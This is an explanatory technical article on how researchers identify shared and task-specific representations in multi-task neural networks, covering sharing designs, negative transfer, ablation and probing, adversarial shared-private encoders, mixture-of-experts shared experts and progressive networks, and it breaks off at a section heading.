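# Inspecting shared and task-specific representations in multi-task neural networks

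## Multi-task networks and how their insides are examined

A multi-task neural network learns two or more tasks using at least some shared parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training. For example, a network might take in a photograph and estimate both how far away each surface is and what sort of object each pixel belongs to. People often use one network for several tasks because it takes less computation than running a separate network for each. Sharing parameters also means that learning one task can affect how well the network learns or performs another, which researchers call transfer. Learning to judge distance, for instance, may make the network better or worse at recognising objects.

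In the standard design, a common trunk of layers turns the input x into a vector h = f(x). Each task t has its own small output network, or head, which computes the answer y_t = g_t(h). The vector h is the network's representation of the input at that layer, and each coordinate is the activity of one unit. A shared representation is a part of this activity that the network uses for more than one task. A task-specific representation is a part that it uses for only one of the tasks tested, though an untested task could use it too.

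A multi-task network's architecture shows which units the tasks can share, but finding out which units they do share requires examining the network after training. Caruana (1997) pointed out in *Multitask Learning* that a unit in a common layer can end up serving only one or a few tasks, because the other tasks' heads can keep their weights on it small.

Whether tasks share parts of a network matters in practice to people who oversee AI systems. A developer often retrains a model to change one behaviour, then tests that behaviour. If the retraining alters parts that other tasks use, the model's behaviour on those tasks can change too, and nobody will notice until those tasks are tested.

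### Ways of sharing parameters

The trunk-and-heads design is called hard parameter sharing. Training minimises a weighted sum of the task losses, L = Σ w_t L_t, where each loss measures how wrong the answers are on one task. Each training step moves the parameters slightly against the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest. The trunk's gradient is the weighted sum of the gradients of all the tasks. *Soft Layer-Specific Multi-Task Summarization with Entailment and Question Generation* (2018) notes that gradients from every task pass directly through the same parameters, which forces all the tasks to share a common representation.

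When a small gradient step of size η is taken on task A's loss alone, task B's loss changes, to first order, by −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B, where both gradients are taken with respect to the trunk's parameters. Task B therefore improves if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, even though the step did not train on it, and gets worse if they point in opposed directions. If the gradients are perpendicular, task B's loss does not change to first order. Only the trunk gradients appear in the formula because updating task A's head does not affect task B's output.

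Soft parameter sharing gives each task its own network and links the networks loosely. One method penalizes the distance between their weights. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, writes this penalty as λ Σ ‖θ_i − θ_j‖², summed over pairs of tasks. With λ = 0 the networks are independent, and as λ grows they approach a single network. *Identifying beneficial task relations for multi-task learning in deep neural networks* (2017) accordingly treats hard sharing as a very crude version of a closely related penalty. Other soft designs connect the networks instead of tying their weights. In a cross-stitch network, for example, each layer passes on a linear mixture of the activity in all the task networks. According to *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), the size of soft-sharing networks tends to grow linearly with the number of tasks.

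With soft sharing, two networks with nearly equal weights compute nearly the same features, but each has its own copy. Removing parts of task A's copy doesn't harm task B, so an experiment that removes parts would detect no sharing, even if the penalty had transferred a great deal of knowledge between the networks during training.

Some designers give a network one encoder for shared features and separate encoders for task-specific ones. Caruana had already found that a small private layer for the main task, next to a larger common layer, sometimes works better than a single common layer. Using too many private layers loses the benefit of training the tasks together, and he knew of no principled way to choose. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a survey that covers both hard and soft sharing, still calls the choice "error-prone".

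### Why related tasks can help each other

Caruana's evidence came from small networks with one common hidden layer. In a simulated driving problem, the network received a strip of 32 pixels across a road and was trained to output a steering direction. He added eight extra tasks, such as locating the left edge of the road and judging the brightness of its surface. The steering error was 16 percent lower than that of the best single-task network on the same images. A medical example used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Hospitals run many laboratory tests only after admission, so the results can't be inputs to a program that helps to decide on admission. Caruana instead trained the network to predict them as extra outputs. Errors in identifying low-risk patients fell by 6 to 12 percent, depending on what fraction of patients the program had to select, though only three of the five differences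 were statistically significant.

Extra outputs might help a network even if their tasks are unrelated to the main one, because they inject noise, which sometimes improves a network, and change the effective learning rate of the early layers. To test this, Caruana randomly shuffled the extra labels among the training cases, which preserved their distribution but destroyed their relation to the main task. The advantage of the extra outputs disappeared. Extra tasks might also help by using up surplus capacity, so he separately compared multi-task networks with single-task networks of many sizes.

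He then described four ways the information in a related task can help, all of which arise because the tasks' error gradients add up at the shared layer.

- Data amplification: two tasks depend on the same feature F, and their labels carry independent noise. The network can average over both sets of labels and so learn F more accurately than from either.
- Attribute selection: where there are many inputs and few matter, the better signal about F also makes it easier to tell which inputs are relevant to it.
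- Eavesdropping: F is easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another. Once the easy task has brought F into the common layer, the head of the hard task can use it.
- Representation bias: training can settle into several different solutions. When one task could end in solution A or B and another in A or C, networks that learned both usually ended in A, the solution that suits both.

In a follow-up to the last experiment, Caruana arranged for the first task always to end in B, while the second, when trained alone, was still equally likely to end in A or C. When the two were trained together, the second task usually ended in C, because training on the first had moved the shared layer away from A. Joint training can therefore shape a task's internal solution even when the two tasks' final solutions have nothing in common.

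Caruana also examined the inside of a trained network, as later inspection studies do. He invented 120 small functions of the form "if A > 1/2 then B, else C", each using three of six input variables, and trained one network with 64 hidden units on all of them. For each function, he measured how sensitive its output was to each hidden unit, and then correlated these sensitivity profiles between functions. The more variables two functions had in common, the more similar their profiles were. Functions with no variables in common had slightly negative correlations, which means that they tended to use different units. Because Caruana had constructed the functions, he knew how related any two of them were, which is rarely possible with natural tasks. The experiment measured how much the functions overlapped in the hidden units they used, but not whether functions with more overlap also gained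 more from each other.

### When transfer hurts

Negative transfer is transfer that makes performance worse. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, argued that the notion means little until someone fixes the comparison. Their definition takes one learning algorithm and measures its error on the target task twice, once with the data of the other task (the source) and once without:

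negative transfer gap = error(source and target data) − error(target data only)

Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. Comparing against the best possible single-task method would mix up the effects of the extra data and a different algorithm. In *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) name four contributing factors: a large difference between source and target data, an unsuitable transfer algorithm, poor source data and poor target data. They credit the discovery to experiments from 2005, but that date seems a little late, since Caruana warned in 1997 that transfer can hurt. He also reported a pneumonia network in which an extra output lowered errors for the lowest-risk patients but slightly raised them for patients at higher risk.

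Kang trained networks to predict properties of metal alloys from their composition. Separate networks explained 89.7 percent of the variance in electrical resistivity and 83.2 percent of the variance in hardness. With hard sharing, these figures fell to 84.2 and 72.4 percent, averaged over five runs. Kang attributes the drop partly to the different physical laws behind the two properties, and cites gradients that were 66 to 75 degrees apart. But an angle below 90 degrees means a positive product in the formula above, so such gradients should help slightly on average. Kang also names another possible cause, the imbalance between 52,388 resistivity samples and 800 hardness samples. A training method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient raised the hardness figure to 85.5 percent, above that of the separate network, so some individual steps probably did conflict even if the typical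 one did not.

The size of the harm depends heavily on the baseline. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained a small network on five vision tasks at once. Its total loss was 19 percent worse than that of five separate networks, each as large as the joint one. Compared with five smaller networks that together used the same amount of computation as the joint one, its loss was about the same (0.34 percent better). Wang and colleagues' definition, read strictly, points to the first comparison, but an engineer with a fixed computing budget would care about the second.

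The term's meaning also depends on the order of training, according to *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025). In joint training, it means mutual interference. When tasks are learned one after another, it can mean that old knowledge obstructs a new task or that the new task erases old knowledge. In fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, it means that earlier learning harms the new task. Why shared layers help in some cases and hurt in others is still an open question. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) describes the factors behind transfer through such layers as unknown and notes that existing hypotheses come from small studies with about a dozen tasks.

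### Tools for looking inside

A unit's selectivity describes which inputs it responds to. Researchers run a labelled dataset through the network and record when the unit is active. A unit that responds to dogs and little else is selective for dogs. The result is only a correlation, and Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Transparent AI* that it depends on the dataset's variety and labelling.

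A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a representation. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains that information. Räuker and colleagues warn that a probe can fail because it is too simple, and can succeed on information that the network never uses.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular unit or larger component. The experimenter removes the component, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures what the network can no longer do. The effect can depend on the context and on what else the experimenter has removed, and an unnatural value such as zero may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the lost information.

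In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the activity of one part from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer moves towards the first. If it does, that part carries information that distinguishes the two answers, and the network uses it.

A double dissociation is a pattern of ablation results in which removing one part of a network harms task A but spares task B, and removing another part does the reverse. Neuropsychologists first looked for this pattern in patients with brain injuries. Finding only half of it is much weaker evidence of specialization, because task A may be more sensitive to any damage.

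Most work on language models applies these tools to transformers, the architecture that nearly all language models use. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones have written. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a weight for each pair of tokens and adds a weighted mixture of information from the others to each token's stream. A feed-forward neuron works on one token at a time, taking a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passing it through a nonlinear function and adding the result back along a fixed direction. Heads and neurons are natural units to ablate, although Räuker and colleagues note that many heads can be removed with little loss, so not every head is worth interpreting.

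### Why the answer depends on the basis

All these tools need a choice of part, and the choice can decide the verdict. Suppose that task A needs a variable z_A and task B needs a variable z_B. The two are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network stores them in two units:

h₁ = (z_A + z_B)/√2

h₂ = (z_A − z_B)/√2

The heads recover them exactly, as z_A = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and z_B = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. With h₁ set to zero, the head for task A returns h₂/√2 = (z_A − z_B)/2, which misses z_A by (z_A + z_B)/2. The mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The error for task B is also 0.5, and zeroing h₂ instead gives the same errors, so both units look perfectly shared. Retraining the heads afterwards would not reduce the error, since h₂/√2 is already the best linear estimate of z_A from h₂ alone.

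The experimenter can instead remove a direction, meaning a fixed combination of the units. The activity along (1,1)/√2 is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which equals z_A. Removing it deletes all the information task A uses without affecting what task B uses.

| What the experimenter removes | Error on task A | Error on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit h₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit h₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction (1,1)/√2 | 1 | 0 |
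| Direction (1,−1)/√2 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show a double dissociation in the same network whose single units overlapped completely. Whether a representation counts as "shared" therefore depends partly on the basis, the set of directions along which we examine it. This is a reason to study subspaces, which are sets of directions that need not line up with single units. But if both tasks needed z_A, removing its direction would harm both, and no change of basis could separate them.

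Here the network has as many units as variables, but real networks seem to have fewer. Räuker and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent many more useful concepts than their layers have independent directions. In this arrangement, called superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, and the features overlap in the same units. For example, two units can store three variables along directions 120 degrees apart. Removing one of these directions deletes its own variable and a quarter of the squared length of each of the others. Every direction in the plane overlaps with at least two of the three variables, so no basis separates them cleanly. An ablation that harms two tasks may therefore have removed a feature that both use, or disrupted two unrelated features whose directions overlap.

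### Four separate questions

The claim that two tasks "share knowledge" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Presence: is the information in the representation? A probe can answer this, and so, more roughly, can selectivity.

Testing whether a network relies on encoded information for a task requires an intervention such as ablation or patching. A vision network might encode the brightness of a scene without using it to name the objects.

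To test whether two tasks use the same part of a network, the experimenter has to intervene on that part and measure both tasks, preferably in more than one basis, given the table above. Showing with a probe that the same information is present under both tasks is not enough, since the network might not use it for one or both of them.

Inspecting a finished multi-task network cannot by itself show whether learning one task helped another, because that requires a comparison with a network trained without the other task. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026) makes such a comparison for a model of graph data (items joined by links). Its three tasks included predicting missing links in ordinary graphs, and each single-task model received exactly as many training steps on its own task as the joint model had spent on it. On link prediction, joint training raised the fraction of all true links that the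 model placed among its top 20 guesses from 40.37 percent to 43.39 percent. Performance on the other two tasks hardly changed. The joint model also received updates from the other tasks, so more training of any kind could account for part of the gain. Caruana's shuffle test would distinguish this effect from a benefit of learning the other tasks.

One task can benefit another in two different ways, depending on whether they are trained together or in sequence. Standley and colleagues compared the gains they measured from joint training with published measurements of how well features learned for one vision task later served another. In the small network, the correlation was −0.12, effectively zero. But five tasks make only ten pairs, so the comparison could have detected only a strong relationship.

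## Networks built with shared and task-specific parts

Some networks are designed with separate encoders for shared and task-specific features. Designers label these encoders "shared" and "private" before anyone has examined them, so the labels still need testing. Some designers also add penalties to the loss that encourage the two kinds of feature to differ.

Liu, Qiu and Huang (2017), in *Adversarial Multi-task Learning for Text Classification*, built a well-known network with shared and task-specific parts. It classifies reviews as positive or negative, and each type of review is a separate task. In one of their examples, the word "infantile" is a complaint in a film review but neutral in a review of baby products. If a shared encoder learns from the film reviews that "infantile" is negative, it can mislead the classifier for baby products.

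### The two encoders and the two penalties

Each encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector of activity after every word. The vector after the last word represents the whole review. For K tasks there are K + 1 encoders. The shared encoder E_s processes every review, and the private encoder E_k processes only the reviews of task k. A review x from task k therefore produces two vectors:

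s = E_s(x; θ_s)

h = E_k(x; θ_k)

The head for task k receives s and h side by side and computes the probability that the review is positive.

The shared encoder can still learn "infantile", because the film task's gradients reach it as well as the film task's private encoder. Each private encoder can also learn its own copy of a generally useful word such as "great". Liu, Qiu and Huang added two penalties, one to discourage each problem.

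To keep task-specific features out of the shared encoder, they trained a task discriminator, a classifier that takes s and estimates which task the review came from:

D(s) = softmax(Us + b)

The discriminator learns to identify the task, while the shared encoder learns to make the discriminator fail. A gradient reversal layer between them lets a single backward pass train both. The layer leaves activations unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so the update that reduces the discriminator's error changes the encoder to increase it. This part of the training requires only the source of each review, not whether it is positive, so it can use reviews without sentiment labels.

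The other penalty discourages private copies of shared features. Let S_k be the matrix whose rows are the shared vectors for the reviews of task k, and H_k the matrix of their private vectors. Each entry of S_kᵀH_k is the product of one shared unit's activity and one private unit's activity, summed over the reviews. A private unit that copies a shared one produces a large entry. The orthogonality penalty is the sum of the squared entries, ‖S_kᵀH_k‖²_F.

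The full training problem is to minimise over the encoders and heads, and maximise over the discriminator, the quantity

Σ_k α_k L_k + λ Σ_k Σ_i log D_k(E_s(x_k,i)) + γ Σ_k ‖S_kᵀH_k‖²_F

Here L_k is the classification loss of task k, α_k is its weight, x_k,i is the i-th review of task k, and D_k is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct task. After a small search on development data, the authors set λ to 0.05 and γ to 0.01. *Empirical Evaluation of Multi-task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats the two penalties as separate techniques that a designer can use independently.

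### What the network gained

The 16 tasks consisted of 14 categories of Amazon product reviews and two collections of film reviews. Each had about 1,400 reviews for training and 400 for testing.

Most of the improvement came from training the tasks together. Networks trained on a single task had an average error of 18.0 percent, while a network with one encoder shared by all tasks had 15.3 percent. Adding private encoders lowered the average to 14.9 percent, but seven of the 16 tasks got worse. Adding both penalties lowered it further to 13.9 percent and improved 14 tasks.

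That last gain of one percentage point is 64 of the 6,400 test reviews, and Liu and colleagues report only one figure per task, with no spread over repeated runs. They credit adversarial training with the gain, but they did not test the two penalties separately, so it could also have come from the orthogonality penalty.

Other design choices can matter as much. Zheng, Chen and Qiu (2018), in *Same Representation, Different Attentions*, trained a shared-private network without either penalty on the same 16 datasets. They used LSTMs that read each review in both directions, and changed several training settings. This network was right 86.2 percent of the time, about the same as the 86.1 percent that follows from the adversarial network's published error rate. (Their own table credits the adversarial network with 87.2 percent, which does not match the 2017 figures.)

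Liu and colleagues also tracked their networks' predicted sentiment after each word of "Five stars, my baby can fall asleep soon in the stroller". The networks with and without the penalties both responded to "Five stars", but the one without them then went wrong at "asleep", presumably because the word is negative in film reviews. A unit in that network's shared encoder reacted to "asleep", whereas the unit they displayed from the other network's shared encoder did not. This compares one chosen unit from each encoder on one sentence, so it shows that this difference can occur but not how often.

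The designers compared the shared and private encoders only by listing words that typically activated each one, for the film and baby tasks. Without the penalties, eight of the nine words listed for the shared encoder, including "infantile", also appeared in a private list. With the penalties, the shared list was "good", "great", "love", "bad" and "poor", none of which appeared in the private lists, and "infantile" appeared only in the private list for films. The designers wanted this pattern, but the lists show only which words activated each encoder, and the words were picked as typical examples. The lists therefore don't establish how completely the encoders separated or whether each task relied on the listed words.

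### Moving the shared encoder to an unseen task

A transfer test gives stronger evidence that the shared encoder holds general knowledge. Liu and colleagues trained the network on 15 tasks, froze the shared encoder's weights, and used the encoder in a new network for the remaining task. They repeated this with each of the 16 tasks held out in turn. In one version, the new head received only the frozen encoder's output. In the other, they added a new private encoder and trained it on the held-out task.

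| Average error (percent) | Joint training on 16 tasks | Frozen shared encoder, new task | Frozen shared encoder plus new private encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and private encoders | 14.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 |
| The same with both penalties | 13.9 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

A frozen encoder that had never been trained on reviews from the task, combined with a new head, had a lower error than networks trained on that task alone, whose error was 18.0 percent. The old private encoders cannot explain this, because the experimenters did not reuse them. When only the frozen encoder was used, the penalties helped in 12 of the 16 tasks, but on electronics they raised the error from 15.3 to 17.8 percent.

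The test is evidence of real transfer because it compares learning a task with and without the help of other tasks. But the transferred knowledge may be quite simple. All 16 tasks involve judging whether a review is positive, so a general vocabulary of praise and complaint could account for much of the benefit. Liu, Qiu and Huang also did not freeze the fully shared network's encoder and reuse it on a new task, so we can't tell whether an encoder must be trained alongside private encoders to become transferable.

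Zheng and colleagues tested a design with no private encoders at all. One LSTM encodes every review, and each task has only a query vector q_k that selects the relevant words. If h_t is the encoder's activity at word t, the weight of that word is

a_t = exp(q_kᵀh_t) / Σ_j exp(q_kᵀh_j)

and the head receives the weighted sum Σ_t a_t h_t. One review in their data condemned a book but praised the film made from it. The query for books put its weight on the complaints, and the network classified the review as negative. With the query for DVDs, the weight moved to the praise and the same review came out positive. The same encoder output therefore contained what both tasks needed, and the difference between the tasks lay in how the network read it.

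In a second version, an additional classifier learns to recognise the product type from the shared encoder's output, and the network computes the query from what this classifier extracts. Training thus encourages the shared encoder to retain the information that the adversarial design is meant to remove.

For their transfer test, Zheng, Chen and Qiu trained each model jointly on six tasks. They then trained it on the other ten tasks instead, froze the shared encoder, and trained the remaining parts on the original six.

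| Accuracy on six tasks (percent) | Joint training on the six | Frozen encoder from the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Private encoders on top of the shared one | 83.12 | 82.54 |
| Private encoders beside the shared one | 83.25 | 82.58 |
| One encoder, fixed query for each task | 84.38 | 86.50 |
| One encoder, query computed from product type | 86.96 | 87.67 |

The rises in the table, on tasks the frozen encoders were not trained on, may reflect extra data more than anything about freezing. The frozen encoders had learned from ten tasks and the others from only six, and the number of tasks matters a good deal. The fixed-query model averaged 88.1 percent on these six tasks when it trained on all 16.

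The shared-private models had the same extra data but still lost a little accuracy. Their private encoders may have learned some generally useful features, which were lost because only the shared encoder was transferred. The orthogonality penalty might reduce this loss, but the test did not include the adversarial model. The encoder that transferred best was one trained to keep information about the type of product, so an encoder can evidently be useful on other tasks without having task information removed.

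### Why a failing discriminator proves little

If the discriminator can no longer tell the tasks apart, it is tempting to conclude that the shared encoder contains no task information. This does not follow. Let T be the task a review comes from, H(T) the uncertainty about T before anyone looks at s, and q(T | s) the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct task. The information that s carries about T then satisfies

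I(s; T) ≥ H(T) + E[log q(T | s)]

With 16 equally common tasks, H(T) is log 16. If a discriminator gives every task a probability of 1/16, the right-hand side is log 16 − log 16 = 0. The inequality then implies only that the information is at least zero, which is always true. A better discriminator might still reveal a lot of information.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained an LSTM to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to recover the author's race, which they estimated from dialect. The data contained equal numbers from two groups, so guessing gives 50 percent. After 50 rounds of training the adversary scored 49.0 percent, so the encoder appeared to have removed the information about race completely. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier,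 with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. It reached 56.0 percent, and 59.7 percent in a further test on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

Without any adversary, a classifier trained afterwards reached 64.5 percent, so adversarial training removed some of the information. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of adversaries sometimes removed more. Five adversaries together brought the figure down to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting eliminated the leakage, and experiments with gender and age gave similar results.

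An adversary is trained on an encoder that changes at every step, while a classifier trained afterwards works with a fixed encoder, which may explain part of the gap. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the words behind the consistently correct predictions were rarer than other words. They suggest that training had updated the encoder's treatment of these words too few times to remove the clues.

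They studied personal attributes rather than task labels, but the mechanism is the same, and the adversarial text classifier seems at least as vulnerable to the problem. The equation for its discriminator describes a single linear layer, although the paper's text calls it a multi-layer perceptron. A linear classifier cannot detect information that takes a curved boundary to separate. Liu and colleagues did not train a second classifier on the finished shared encoder, so their results don't show how much task information it retained.

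Even perfect removal would not ensure that a representation is shared in the sense used here, which requires the network to use it for more than one task. The discriminator tests whether the shared activity has the same distribution in every task, and a feature can meet either condition without the other. Suppose that a feature occurs equally often in reviews of cameras and toys, but only the head for toys gives it any weight. The discriminator cannot use this feature to distinguish the tasks, so the adversarial penalty does not discourage it, although only one task uses it. Or suppose that 80 percent of the reviews in one task are positive and 20 percent in another. Sentiment then helps to identify the task, so the penalty will push the encoder to discard it, even though both tasks need it.

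A low orthogonality penalty also doesn't guarantee that the shared and private representations hold different information. Suppose a shared unit holds a value z that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and a private unit holds z². The average of their product, z³, is zero, so the pair adds nothing to the penalty even though the shared unit's value determines the private unit's. The network can also lower the penalty without separating the representations. Dividing a private encoder's output by ten makes the penalty a hundred times smaller, and the head can compensate by multiplying its weights on that output by ten.

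Ablating the shared vector, or selected directions in it, and then each private vector would test the labels more directly. The 2017 paper reports no such experiment.

### When separation recovers real factors

Training provably finds the right division under certain conditions. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, assume that a true encoder f turns each input x into m factors, such as an object's shape and colour. The labels of task t depend on W_t f(x), where the matrix W_t has one column per factor, and a column is zero if the task does not use that factor. A different encoder g and different heads have to learn from the labels what the factors are and which tasks use them.

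Fitting the labels alone cannot identify the factors. For any invertible matrix L,

W_t f(x) = (W_t L⁻¹)(L f(x))

so an encoder that computes Lf(x), with heads adjusted to match, makes exactly the same predictions as the true one. The rotated units in the earlier two-variable example are one case of this. Researchers call factors identifiable if the data and the training objective rule out such alternatives. The aim here is to guarantee g(x) = DPf(x), where P only reorders the factors and D only rescales them.

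The extra ingredient is sparsity. If a task uses one factor and the encoder mixes that factor into two features, the head needs both features. Lachapelle, Deleu and their colleagues therefore require each learned head to use no more features than the true head uses factors. They prove that any continuous encoder that fits the data as well as possible under this limit satisfies g(x) = DPf(x), provided that several conditions hold:

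- The heads are linear, and two different values of W_t f(x) always give different distributions of labels.
- The factors vary enough for some m inputs to have linearly independent factor vectors. The tasks vary enough for some m rows of their weight matrices to be linearly independent.
- There are infinitely many tasks. Among those that use the same set S of factors, the weights vary freely, so that for any fixed nonzero vector a, the probability that W_S a = 0 is zero.
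- For every factor j, the tasks that do not use j must together use all the other factors. In symbols, the union of all sets S that leave out j is {1, …, m} without j.

Unlike many earlier results, the theorem does not require the factors to be statistically independent. But training requires the number of factors each task uses or, in a variant of the theorem, the average number.

The last condition fails if there is more than one factor and some factor serves every task, because no task leaves that factor out. The theorem therefore does not cover networks with a feature common to all their tasks, which is what the shared encoder in a shared-private network is supposed to provide.

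A small example shows what can go wrong. Let factor c serve all tasks, while a serves only tasks of type A and b only tasks of type B. Now replace a with a′ = a + c. A head of type A can still compute its answer from two features:

w_c c + w_a a = (w_c − w_a)c + w_a a′

Heads of type B never used a, so nothing changes for them. The new feature satisfies the sparsity limit, although the supposedly task-specific a′ now contains the common factor. Replacing c with c + a would not work, because heads of type B would then need three features instead of two. In this example, sparsity isolates the common factor but does not prevent the task-specific feature from also containing it. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture more generally that some groups of factors would remain mixed without their last condition.

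They tested a practical version of the method on computer-generated images with known factors. The labels were sparse weighted sums of those factors plus noise, and a penalty on the size of the head weights replaced the strict limit on their number. At suitable penalty strengths, the method recovered the factors well even when they were strongly correlated, while a rival method that assumes the factors are independent did much worse. Choosing the penalty strength is difficult when the true factors are unknown, because an encoder that mixes the factors can predict new data just as well as one that separates them.

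They also applied sparse heads to ordinary photographs, which have no known factors to recover. The fraction of tasks that used a feature declined gradually from the most widely used feature to the least. If natural tasks generally behave like this, dividing features strictly into "shared" and "private" is a simplification, since many features serve several tasks but not all.

### Splitting a network after training

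Yang, Ye and Wang (2022), in *Factorizing Knowledge in Neural Networks*, began with a network that had already learned several tasks and divided its knowledge among new ones. They call this knowledge factorisation. A common network produces a vector z for all tasks, a small network for task j produces a vector t_j, and a head combines the two. Training teaches this combination to imitate the original network's answers as well as to predict the correct labels. It also maximises an approximation of

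I(t_j; y_j) + α I(x; z) − β I(x; t_j)

where x is the input and y_j is the label for task j. The task vector should be informative about its own label but retain as little else about the input as possible. The common vector should retain as much of the input as it can.

"Common" therefore means almost the opposite of what it means in the adversarial classifier. This objective does not remove information from z when only one task needs it, and an encoder that preserved the entire input would score perfectly on that term. A designer could reasonably want such a network as a general starting point, but readers can infer little from the label "common" about which tasks use which features.

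Yang and colleagues used a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment to compare the task networks' activity on the same inputs. The task networks resembled each other less than ordinary student networks did, where each student learned one task by imitating the original network. This supports the claim that the task networks became more specialised. However, the common network could still contain specialised knowledge, because low similarity among the t_j does not limit what z contains.

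When retrained on new image datasets, the common network reached 69.17 percent accuracy on bird species and 72.37 percent on indoor scenes. The ordinary ImageNet network from which it was extracted reached 65.28 and 65.19 percent. The gain could come from the division or from the additional training that extraction involved, because the comparison did not include a network that had received similar training without the division.

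### Shared experts in language models

Some large language models also reserve parts for common knowledge. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward network in a transformer layer. A router chooses a few experts for each token, so the model can have many parameters without using them all at every step. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, argued that this arrangement wastes capacity because tokens sent to different experts may need some of the same knowledge, which several experts then have to learn separately. They therefore made some experts process every token.

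If u is the vector for a token as it enters the layer, the output is

u + Σ_shared FFN_i(u) + Σ_routed g_i FFN_i(u)

where FFN_i is expert i. For a routed expert, the router computes a score from the match between u and a learned vector e_i. The factor g_i equals this score if it is among the highest and zero otherwise. Shared experts have no such factor, so they always contribute in full. Dai, Deng and their colleagues also divided the experts into smaller ones, which allows more varied combinations. Choosing two of 16 experts gives 120 possibilities, and choosing eight of 64 gives more than 4.4 billion. The review *DeepSeek* (2025) describes this type of layer as a component of the company's models.

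The label "shared" implies less here than it does in the text classifier, because it means only that the expert is always active. Training includes no discriminator and no orthogonality penalty between shared and routed experts, and the text has no task labels. The designers expect common knowledge to collect in the shared expert because it is always active.

To test the shared expert's role, Dai and colleagues took a model with one shared and 63 routed experts per layer, of which seven routed experts were active for each token. They replaced the shared expert with an eighth routed expert, which kept the amount of computation the same. The model's loss on a broad collection of text rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which is worse than the 2.060 of an ordinary model with a tenth of the parameters. They conclude that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts lack.

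The finished model clearly depends on its shared expert, but it is less clear why. The routed experts were always trained with the shared one present, and switching it off removes a contribution from every token in all nine layers. This could disrupt the later layers even if the shared expert held no particular body of common knowledge. A comparable model trained from the start without a shared expert had a loss of only 1.867, so other experts can evidently learn to do most of what it does. The number of shared experts also made little difference, with losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 for models with one, two and four.

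The experimenters measured the loss on the text as a whole, not task by task, so they could not tell whether the shared expert serves all tasks equally or whether removing a routed expert harms only some tasks. In a separate test, they blocked the highest-scoring routed experts for each token. The loss rose more than in a comparison model with no shared expert, which suggests that the routed experts were less interchangeable than those in the comparison model. But they might specialise in certain kinds of word, for example, rather than in tasks.

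In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added eight small experts to each of two language models, trained them on 15 language tasks, and recorded which experts the router favoured for each task in the final layer. Many experts were active for several tasks. They also report overlapping neurons, and conclude that giving tasks separate experts does not prevent them from interfering with one another.

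The setup made some overlap inevitable. The router selected four of the eight experts, so two tasks could use entirely different experts, but any third task had to reuse some. Even if each task always used the same four experts, an expert would serve 7.5 of the 15 tasks on average. The paper also describes training each task independently, in which case the same expert may have learned different things in different runs. The experts were added for fine-tuning, so the result does not show how work is divided among the routed experts of a model like DeepSeekMoE.

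The same paper proposes dividing a model by "basic abilities" instead of by task. The method splits each weight matrix into mutually orthogonal pieces, starting with those that contribute most to the matrix, and makes each group of pieces an expert. During training it keeps regrouping the pieces so that the gradients of different experts stay as close to orthogonal as possible. It scored an average of 2.68 points higher than the best previous method on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The initial division depends only on the weights, and many other divisions would be just as orthogonal, so calling each piece an ability would need separate evidence, such as an ablation that removes one piece and harms only the tasks that require that ability.

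## Progressive networks and the use a new task makes of old features

Encoders trained side by side can each learn their own copy of a useful feature, which makes it hard to tell which task the feature came from. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) trained networks on tasks one after another and gave each task its own set of layers. These layers stop changing once training on their task ends, so every feature in them predates the next task. Researchers can then measure how much a new task uses features learned for an old one.

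### How a new column reads the old ones

A progressive network starts as an ordinary network, called a column. The designer trains it on the first task and then freezes its weights. For the second task, the designer adds another column with random weights, which sees the same kind of input. Each of its layers after the first receives the activity of the layer below it in its own column. Through lateral connections, it also receives the activity of the layer below in the old column. A third column reads both earlier ones, and so on. The activity of layer i in column k is

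h_i^(k) = f( W_i^(k) h_{i−1}^(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i^(k:j) h_{i−1}^(j) )

Here W holds the column's own weights, U^(k:j) holds the lateral weights from column j to column k, and f replaces negative values with zero. Training on task k changes only the W and U of column k. The old columns receive no input from the new one, so their outputs on the old tasks do not change. The new column can use an old feature as it is, combine it with new ones, or ignore it by keeping the lateral weights near zero.

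In practice, Rusu and colleagues used slightly more complex lateral connections, called adapters. An adapter first multiplies the old activity by a learned number, because activity in different columns can have different scales. It then compresses the result through a small extra layer.

### Two measures of dependence

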